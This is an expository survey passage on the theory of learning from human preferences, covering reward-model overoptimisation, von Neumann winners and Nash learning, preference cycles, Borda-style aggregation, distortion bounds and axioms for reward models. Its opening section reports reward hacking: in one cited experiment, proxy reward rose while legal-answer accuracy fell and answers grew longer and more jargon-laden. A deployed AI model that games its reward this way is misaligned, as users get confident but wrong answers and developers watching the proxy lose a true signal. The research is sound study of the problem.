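Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. The gold score declines instead, so some of the proxy's errors must be related to quality or have a non-normal distribution.

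In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance, but beyond that the gold scores improved steadily as data increased. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work often takes the proxy as given, without examining how far the proxy's preference data allow a policy to move. It analyses the amount of data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets.

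DPO and its relatives overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-$n$ curve, a quadratic in $d$ (the square root of the divergence), fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the data don't single out one formula.

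Researchers still use gold models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) draws 256 responses per prompt to compare reward models under equal optimisation pressure, and checks 10% of the samples from reinforcement learning against the gold reward. But a gold model is also a neural network and may make the same errors as its proxies.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring whether a model answers legal questions correctly. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After the full run, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

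The logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. If the log averages over tokens, as is common, that is about 2 nats for a 300-token answer, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. The experiment also measures correctness, not labellers' preferences. But accuracy fell from early in training, with no initial improvement between the checkpoints, so a developer who watched only the proxy reward and the divergence would have had no warning.

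## Choosing a policy when no reward function fits

The guarantees for reward models and DPO define success in terms of a hidden reward. When majority preferences form a cycle, no reward function fits them, so the best policy must be defined another way. Voting theory offers two possible definitions.

### The Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. One can exist even when other responses form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one response beats three others with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote, while those three form a cycle.

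Reward models can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In another of their examples, two of five labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by three votes to two. But A beats B by five votes to zero, so A wins the most votes overall, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks A first if it is fitted to data in which each pair appears equally often.

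A three-way cycle has no Condorcet winner, but it does have a von Neumann winner, a policy $\pi$ (possibly random) that wins at least half the time against every other policy. This means that $P(\pi \succ \pi') \ge 1/2$ for every other policy $\pi'$, where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a labeller prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. A von Neumann winner always exists when there are finitely many responses, and the proof is short.

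1. $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is an average over the responses of both policies, so von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies:
$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = \min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$
2. Call this common value $v$. Since $P(\pi \succ \pi') = 1 - P(\pi' \succ \pi)$, the right side also equals $1 - \max_{\pi'}\min_{\pi} P(\pi' \succ \pi)$, which is $1 - v$.
3. Therefore $v = 1/2$, and the policy that attains the maximum on the left wins at least half the time against any rival.

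In the earlier cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3), a policy that gives each response a third of the time beats A half the time, because $\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac23\right) = \tfrac12$. By symmetry, it also wins half the time against B and C, and therefore against any mixture of the three. A policy that always gives A loses to C two-thirds of the time.

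If the majorities differ in size, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B with 90% of the vote, while B beats C and C beats A with 60% each. The von Neumann winner gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each. A has the highest average win rate, but C is the only response that beats it, so a policy that sometimes gives B has to give C often to win at least half the time against A.

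### What winning half the time guarantees

The guarantee holds against every rival at once, and it needs neither a reward function nor a link function. The policy also handles paraphrases well. If a paraphrase of A is added to the even cycle, and it ties with A and has the same win rates as A against B and C, then B and C each keep a probability of one third, and A and its paraphrase share the remaining third. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all pairs equally often would now rank C first, only because C beats both versions of A. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem from voting theory that no other rule both handles paraphrases in this way and ensures that two populations with the same winner keep that winner when they merge.

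The von Neumann winner also changes smoothly with the population. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three groups of people produce a nearly even cycle of preferences. If one group grows from 32.3% to 34.3% of the population, the policy that maximises the fitted reward switches from always giving one response to always giving another, but no response's probability under the winner changes by more than two percentage points.

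The winner can still serve people badly. If the even cycle comes from three equal groups with consistent rankings, as in the earlier example, everyone gets their least favourite response a third of the time. Someone who asks the same question twice may get contradictory answers, which is tolerable for dinner suggestions but not for drug doses. And if 51% slightly prefer A to B while 49% find A offensive, the winner always gives A, because it is defined by how many people prefer each response, not by how much they gain or lose.

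When a hidden reward does exist and each action always has the same result, the policy with the highest reward is also a von Neumann winner. When results are random, the two can differ. In the earlier example, one policy has an average return of 1.1 but wins only 28% of comparisons against a guaranteed return of 1, so the von Neumann winner takes the guaranteed return.

The proof also assumes that developers can use any mixture of the available policies. A single neural network may be unable to represent a mixture of two others, so developers might have to keep several networks and choose among them at random.

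### Finding the winner by playing a game

The proof treats the problem as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred response. If both choose the same von Neumann winner, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

Wang and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps. They give each player a separate copy of the environment, which the other player can neither see nor affect. People compare the two resulting trajectories, and the first player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its trajectory. In any equilibrium of this game, both players' policies are von Neumann winners for the original task.

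The game is easier to solve if people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is when a robot has finished. Each player can then run an existing algorithm for environments whose rewards change unpredictably between episodes. One person compares the two final states, the player with the preferred state receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0, and earlier steps earn nothing. In an environment small enough to tabulate, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of comparisons is of order

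$$\frac{S^2 A H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

for a policy that no rival beats more than $1/2 + \epsilon/2$ of the time. With ten states, five actions, ten steps and a limit of 55%, that is about 50 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Unlike the bounds for hidden rewards, this one has no factor of $1/\alpha^2$, so near-unanimous votes do not weaken it. The method needs to estimate how often each player wins, not the size of the reward gap behind each win. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee of a similar form for the case where people judge whole trajectories, but it requires a class of candidate preference functions that contains the true one.

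Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that training a single policy against itself is enough to approximate a von Neumann winner. One policy can play both sides because the game is symmetric, so two copies of the same algorithm that start from the same policy would make identical moves. In each round, a response earns a reward according to how often it beats the policy's current responses, and the policy shifts towards responses with higher rewards. The average of the policies over $T$ rounds approaches a von Neumann winner, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the error falls as $1/T$.

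The guarantee covers the average policy over training, not the last one. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on cyclic preferences, in which each direction of travel loses to the next one around the circle. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles, as the theory predicts for the average, but stopping at any one moment would have left a robot that favoured one direction. In a simpler test with three options and three groups of people, self-play found the winner almost exactly, while training on a reward model usually ended with a single option.

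### Nash learning for language models

Storing and averaging many large language models is expensive, so Munos and colleagues designed a method whose last policy converges. They first train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses together and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its predictions don't depend on how often people compared each pair, whereas a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a cycle does. They then look for the equilibrium of a game with the payoff

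$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique. To find it, their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. Form an opponent $\tilde\pi_t$ by moving the current policy slightly towards the reference policy. Its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\lambda}$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size.
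2. Make responses that beat this opponent more likely, by setting $\pi_{t+1}(y)$ proportional to $\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta_t P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$.

After $T$ steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most $8/(\lambda^2(T+1))$. Getting within 0.01 nats takes at most 800 steps with $\lambda = 1$ and 80,000 with $\lambda = 0.1$. The theorem assumes that every step uses the exact win rate of every possible response, so it applies to a policy stored as a table of probabilities but not to one represented by a neural network.

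The penalty also weakens the equilibrium's guarantee. Another policy with a divergence of $D$ nats from the reference can beat the equilibrium policy up to $1/2 + \lambda D$ of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a policy 10 nats from the reference could win up to 60% of comparisons.

Munos and colleagues tested neural-network versions on summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best variant beat a conventional RLHF model in 60% of comparisons, but they warn that the two approaches used different learned models and that the test was not meant to show which is better. The experiment is more informative about the choice of training opponent. A policy trained only to beat the initial model did so 94% of the time but lost 79% of its comparisons with a policy trained by self-play.

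### Regret bounds for bilinear preferences

These results take preference probabilities as given or learn them in small environments. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a learner that must estimate them from votes during training. They assume that

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\phi(x,y)^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y')\big),$$

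where $\phi$ gives $d$ known features of a response and $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix with $\Theta^\top = -\Theta$. Two features are enough for a cycle. Place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle, and let the score of one response against another be 0.8 times the sine of the angle between them. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so each response beats the next with a log-odds of 0.69, or a probability of 2/3. A Bradley–Terry reward that is linear in known features is also a special case.

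Regret here adds up, over $T$ rounds, how far the learner's policy falls below one half against its strongest opponent, penalties included. In each round, the learner plays the equilibrium for its current estimate of $\Theta$, and people compare its response with one from a separate exploration policy. With a logistic link, the regret is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{d^4}{\lambda\, C_{\min}}(\log T)^2,\;\; \frac{d^2}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\,\sqrt{T}\,\log T\right\}.$$

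The number $C_{\min}$ comes from a feature-diversity assumption, which requires the exploration policy's responses to vary in every direction of the feature space. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over those responses must be at least $C_{\min} > 0$. With this assumption, the bound avoids a factor of $e^{9/\lambda}$ from earlier work on the KL penalty, which is about $10^{39}$ at $\lambda = 0.1$. The bound also holds for any strongly convex penalty, because such a penalty makes the shortfall proportional to the square of the estimation error.

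A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret is of order $C_{\min}^{-2}\sqrt{rT/\lambda}$, where the rank of $\Theta$ is at most $2r$. This bound has no separate factor of $d$, which helps when a few patterns explain most preferences. But the features have length at most 1, so $C_{\min}$ cannot exceed $1/d$, and $C_{\min}^{-2}$ is at least $d^2$. For an embedding with 4,096 features, neither algorithm's bound is informative before about $10^{18}$ rounds, even if we ignore constants and logarithms. The regret also excludes the exploration policy's responses, which may be poor.

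### How likely cycles are

Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of labellers of at least three, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that each labeller independently draws a strict ranking of all $n$ responses. The result holds when every ranking is equally likely, and also under the Luce model, where each response has a weight between two fixed positive limits. In that model, a labeller builds the ranking from the top, picking each response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. In both cases, the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

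If three labellers rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a cycle in the majority preferences. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least $1 - 0.944^{10}$, or 44%. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7%. Adding labellers has a much smaller effect. For three responses, the chance rises only to 8.8% in the limit of very many labellers.

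Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but their assumptions support only a weaker conclusion. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn labeller prefers a response with weight $w$ to one with weight $w'$ with probability $w/(w+w')$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward $\log w$. A reward function therefore fits the whole population perfectly, and the cycles come from taking majorities in a small panel. If the responses are fixed and their weights differ, the cycles disappear as the panel grows. When all rankings are equally likely, cycles persist only among near-ties. With 1,000 labellers, majorities are then typically within about two percentage points of an even split, so choosing the wrong response makes little difference.

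Measured rates do not settle how common cycles are among people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds at least one cycle among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, but the "voters" are metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the search tries every combination of three metrics. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that GPT-4-Turbo judges inconsistently, generally more often when the compared models are close in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo is even less consistent. The cycle rates reported earlier also come from AI judges. People's Chatbot Arena votes have a small cyclic component, but it concerns whole models rather than responses to one prompt.

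### The case for keeping a scalar reward

A reward model scores each response once, so ranking 256 responses takes 256 evaluations, while a model that processes responses in pairs needs up to 32,640. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* avoids most of these evaluations by computing an embedding for each response and combining the embeddings afterwards. Its model adds a cyclic part to an ordinary reward, which improved one 2-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 1.23%.

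The same paper gives a reason to keep the scalar part even when cycles exist. On the circle described above, no response can beat all three members of a cycle, because all three would have to lie within the same half-circle. Adding dimensions helps, but for any fixed number of them, there is some cycle for which no response beats every member. With a scalar reward, a high score is enough to represent a response that does.

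Reward models can also be more robust to noise. When Swamy and colleagues randomly reversed some preferences, self-play matched a reward model on some control tasks and did noticeably worse on others, probably because fitting a reward model averages out the errors. In the earlier tests, allowing for cyclic preferences also did little to improve predictions of Arena votes.

The rarity of cycles does not fully justify using a scalar reward, since the five-labeller example has no cycle and the fitted reward still picks the wrong response. Collecting new comparisons can reduce this risk. Self-play also uses a scalar reward, the win rate against the current policy, but this reward changes as the policy does. Swamy and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF may therefore approach the von Neumann winner on average if developers keep collecting comparisons from the current policy and refit the reward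 model often enough.

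## What is optimised when people disagree

Labellers can disagree deeply even when their majority preferences don't form a cycle. A reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons still gives each response a single score, so fitting it amounts to holding a vote. Voting theory identifies which voting rule is being used and offers a way to measure how much people lose under it.

### Ranking by average win rate

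Fix a prompt, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which developers draw the responses that people compare. The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against a response drawn from $\mu$:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put forward a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks responses by Borda score. Their theorem assumes:

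- unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally common;
- a reward model that can score each response separately;
- a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps them finite when people are unanimous.

A survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), gives a short proof that also covers unequal sampling, as long as the two responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$ and the best fit is finite. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

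$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[\sigma(\hat r(y) - \hat r(z))\big].$$

The right side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Zermelo gave this identity in 1929, but only for preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model.

The rule changes if developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, as many do. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting then ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote, which is Copeland's rule.

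If people choose consistently and all pairs are compared equally often, a response's Borda score is the average, over people, of the share of responses that each person ranks below it. How strongly a person prefers one response to another therefore affects the score only if it changes their ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A few users need the information badly, but training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

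Borda's rule also rewards dishonest voting. In the earlier example with five labellers, A has seven wins, C six and B two. If the three who rank C first falsely claim to prefer B to A, A drops to four wins and C comes first.

### Two responses and two kinds of user

Suppose 60% of users value response $x$ at 0.1 and $y$ at 0, while the other 40% value $x$ at 0 and $y$ at 1. Average utility is 0.06 for $x$ and 0.40 for $y$. Each user chooses by a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and choice sharpness $\beta$, so $x$ wins a share

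$$0.6\,\sigma(0.1\beta) + 0.4\,\sigma(-\beta)$$

of all comparisons. At $\beta = 5$ this is about 38%. The majority cares little and picks $x$ only 62% of the time, while the minority picks $y$ 99% of the time. A reward model fitted to these votes ranks $y$ first, as it should. At $\beta = 50$, even the majority's mild preference is almost always decisive, so $x$ wins about 60% of comparisons and ranks first. A policy that always gives $x$ then achieves 15% of the available average utility. The switch happens when $\beta$ is about 16.

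The failure at high $\beta$ comes partly from a lack of information. If users were perfectly consistent and the minority valued $y$ at 0.1 instead of 1, every vote would stay the same, but $x$ would be the better response on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic algorithm can always rank responses by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

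They also show that the fitted ranking is right if each person's utility for a response equals the population average plus a deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response (with a mild condition on its shape). Ordinary variation in taste might satisfy this condition. The two-response example does not, because opinions about $y$ vary ten times as much as opinions about $x$.

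### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage. Users have utilities between 0 and 1 and make Bradley–Terry choices with a common $\beta$. Write $U(\pi)$ for the average utility of a policy across users, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that a method returns with unlimited comparisons. The method's distortion is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_\pi U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)},$$

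the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility achieved. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. In the two-response example at $\beta = 50$, the ratio is 6.7 for that one population.

If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. The proof constructs a population whose votes carry no information. Take $\beta = 10$, and let 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few strong votes for the special response exactly balance the many weak votes against it, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. Developers have nothing to tell them which response is special, and with enough responses a guess will almost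 surely miss it. Its average utility is 0.048, against 0.0095 for the others, a ratio of 5.

With several comparisons per user, a method might detect that the people who vote for the special response are indifferent among the rest. The lower bound still holds for any method that gives at most an equal share of probability to a response that loses every majority contest. RLHF and Nash learning are both methods of this kind.

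Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, matches the lower bound exactly. The proof uses the shape of the logistic function. Between reward differences of 0 and $\beta$, it rises no faster than its slope at zero and stays above the straight line joining its endpoints. For any two utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, this implies

$$\sigma(\beta(u - v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - \big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big)\,v.$$

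Let $u$ be a user's utility for a response from the Nash policy, and let $v$ be their utility for one from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any rival, so the left side is at least zero when averaged over users and responses. The average of the right side must then be at least zero too, and rearranging shows that the highest average utility is at most $D(\beta)$ times the Nash policy's.

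Gölz and colleagues apply the inequality twice to show that RLHF without a KL limit has distortion at most $D(\beta)^2$. For large $\beta$, they also construct populations on which its distortion is close to $\beta$, so the worst case lies between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting.

| $\beta$ | Share who pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, and best possible with one comparison each | Upper bound for RLHF, no KL limit |
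|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues consider 4.6 a plausible value of $\beta$ and 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. A guarantee of 2.34 still allows a policy that delivers only 43% of the achievable average utility.

### What a KL limit does to the bounds

Nash learning keeps its guarantee when the KL divergence from the reference policy is limited, if the benchmark is the best policy within the same limit. Under such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, as a construction with three responses shows.

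1. Nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. One user in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. Average utility is 0.1 for A and 0.0002 for B.
2. C is 100,000 times as common in the comparisons as A or B, so the rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C.
3. Both nearly always lose to C. But the rare enthusiasts give B a win rate of 0.025%, against 0.022% for A, so B gets the higher reward.
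4. The reference policy gives A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. The KL limit is large enough to allow a free choice between A and B but too small to make C common.

RLHF therefore moves nearly all the probability to B. If C is rare enough under the reference policy, the resulting policy has about 1/500 of the average utility of always giving A. Without the KL limit, the mistake would be harmless, because C has the highest reward and is also the best response.

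When developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena does something like this by showing new and highly ranked models more often.

The exponential example requires comparisons drawn from a distribution very different from the reference policy. Developers avoid that mismatch when they compare samples from the reference policy. Nobody has determined RLHF's distortion in that case, and Gölz and colleagues establish only a lower bound of about $\beta$.

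### Guarantees for groups

A policy can satisfy a bound on the whole population's average utility and still serve some groups very badly. If a chatbot has some information about its users, it can give different people different responses. In the two-response example, giving each kind of user their favourite response raises average utility to 0.46, more than any single policy can achieve.

Real groups overlap, since one person may be a parent, a home worker and a coffee expert. If they didn't, developers could run Nash learning separately on each group. Treating every combination of 20 overlapping groups as its own population would split the data into up to about a million parts.

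*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids this with an algorithm that keeps one candidate policy and one weight for each group. Each user receives a weighted mixture of the policies of the groups they belong to, and their one comparison updates all of those groups. As comparisons accumulate, the distortion for every group falls to at most $D(\beta)$, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and varies inversely with the size of the smallest group.

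The factor $D(\beta)$ can't be improved if group membership is unrelated to preferences. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. So the guarantee is most useful when developers choose groups whose members have similar preferences.

The worst-case sample size is large. With four responses, six groups and a KL limit of 0.5 nats, the theorem requires about a million comparisons to ensure, with 95% confidence, that within a group making up a fifth of the population, no fixed policy beats the learned one by more than 55% to 45%.

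In an experiment, about 3,000 comparisons were enough for a clear improvement. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one perfectly consistent choice per person. The worst-off of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08 with the new algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning did worse than random serving by this measure. It raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, which used ratings by a language model playing different personas, the distortion was 1.07 with the new algorithm and 1.36 with Nash learning. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data, so groups chosen without that knowledge might benefit less.

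### Reversing a unanimous preference

Voting theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, properties that any acceptable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that a response everyone prefers to another gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it.

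Borda's rule satisfies the first axiom but not the second. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model, a weighted sum of fixed features, can violate both when fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss or many other convex losses. This can happen even if every voter's preferences are linear in the same features and voters compare all pairs equally often.

The violation is easiest to see if each "voter" is a principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, with its own ranking of the responses. Hollender and Kraiczy recommend this reading in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), partly because a large group of human raters will seldom be unanimous. In an example adapted from their construction, two-thirds of the votes on each pair go to the more helpful response and one-third to the more harmless one.

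| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| C | 2 | −6 | 0.45 |
| D | 10 | −10 | 0.88 |

B is more helpful and more harmless than A, so every vote between them goes to B. Yet the best linear fit, 0.0193 times helpfulness minus 0.0684 times harmlessness, ranks B below A.

A and B have nearly the same features, so a linear reward has to give them nearly the same score. It then fits the votes best when C's score is about 60% of the way from A and B's scores to D's. C has a fifth of D's helpfulness but 60% of its harm, so harm predicts the votes better than helpfulness does, and the fit gives harm a positive weight. Ranking A and B in the wrong order barely worsens the fit, because their scores are so close. A model that could score each response separately would rank B above A.

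More flexible models don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the learned reward can still reverse a unanimous preference when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights. They conjecture the same for transformers of a fixed size. A large enough model avoids the reversal for any given set of responses, but Dong and colleagues found that richer features can expose more cycles.

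Their repair changes the data instead. In feature space, the difference between two responses has a direction and a length. Suppose that the differences between compared responses cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, and that at least two voters differ. Then the best-fitting linear reward model respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses that nobody compared. With such data, and with the overall size of the weights fixed, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between the reward model's weights and the voter's own. If the model's weights reversed a unanimous preference, turning them towards the direction that everyone prefers would reduce their angle to every voter's weights and lower the loss, so they could not have been the best fit.

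Developers can equalise the lengths of the differences by rescaling. In the example, the difference between A and D is 50 times as long as the one between A and B, which gives it far more influence. Covering all directions is harder and may require new comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many. Their theorem also applies only to linear rewards and doesn't guarantee majority consistency. They doubt that majority consistency is desirable here, since with two kinds of voter it would give all influence to whichever kind makes up 51%.

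Ge and colleagues satisfy both axioms with a different rule, which builds a ranking from the top. It considers the responses that a linear reward can put in the next place without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This replaces the usual training by gradient descent on a loss. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, allow a separate correction to each response's linear reward and keep the corrections as small as the axioms permit. The corrections don't carry over to new responses, so developers can deploy only the linear part, which isn't guaranteed to satisfy the axioms. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, the linear part violated the axioms 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

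### Whether average utility is the right aim

The distortion bounds and axiom violations describe the worst populations and datasets that theorists can construct, so actual results can be much better. In the coffee experiment, choices were perfectly consistent, which made the theoretical bound infinite, yet Nash learning's distortion in the worst-off group was only 1.28. That is one dataset with four options, which is not enough to show that large distortions are rare.

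The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. Adding 1 to every utility in the two-response example changes nobody's choices, but it reduces the ratio at $\beta = 50$ from 6.7 to 1.3. The bounds rely heavily on everyone having the same $\beta$, since someone who chooses decisively looks the same in the data as someone who cares a lot.

The case for average utility is partly technical. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that maximising the sum of users' expected utilities is the same as maximising their average utility, so policy training needs only that one reward function. Average utility would also have helped the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda's rule dampens extreme preferences, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable responses.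 Critics regard this as a bias towards blandness.

Other aims lead to different policies. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, in which a group's influence on the policy reflects its share of the population. Another approach maximises the utility of the worst-off group. For the two kinds of user in the earlier example, the aims compare as follows.

| Aim | How often the policy gives $x$ | Average utility |
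|---|---|---|
| highest average utility | never | 0.40 |
| satisfy the majority | always | 0.06 |
| proportional shares | 60% | 0.20 |
| best outcome for the worse-off group | 91% | 0.09 |

The last policy gives both groups an expected utility of 0.09. It favours $x$ because the majority gains so little from $x$ that it must receive $x$ often to match the minority's expected utility. No theorem about preference learning establishes which of these rows is best, but a developer who fits a single reward model implicitly chooses one, and which one depends on $\beta$.

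### Several rewards, or more comparisons per person

Some methods represent disagreement explicitly instead of averaging over it. Gölz and colleagues cite work that sorts users into clusters, fits a reward model to each and then combines the models, for example by maximising the reward of the worst-off cluster. Developers then choose the rule for combining them openly. But the scores of two clusters are comparable only if preferences of equal strength lead members of both to choose equally consistently, and a single comparison per user gives little basis for sorting users into clusters.

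Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, with nothing to mark which are which. An ordinary reward model trained on all of the data scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which aim to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Ranking responses by a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, cut this to 13%. Accuracy at picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts fell from 68% to 66%. The pessimistic score works because the two kinds of label differ most on responses that are both helpful and harmful. Ranking by this score sacrifices average utility to avoid responses that some labellers would strongly reject.

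Repeated comparisons by the same person provide information that single votes lack. A single vote from each of many users reveals the average of $\sigma(\beta(u-u'))$, but the ranking by average utility depends on the average of $u-u'$, and the first can exceed $1/2$ when the second is negative. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many times each user must vote on the same pair before the ranking by average utility can be recovered.

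Estimating each user's utilities by maximum likelihood and averaging the results works poorly. The estimates have to stay within the possible range, which biases them by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ votes, and adding more users doesn't remove the bias. A better estimate uses the series

$$\beta(u-u') = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user picks the first response. If that response wins $W$ of the $d$ votes, the difference $H_W - H_{d-W}$, with $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$, has an average equal to exactly the first $d$ terms. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows. To separate responses whose average utilities differ by $\Delta$, it is therefore enough for each user to give a number of votes proportional to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method needs fewer in general.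 A version that randomises the number of votes needs only a constant number per user on average.

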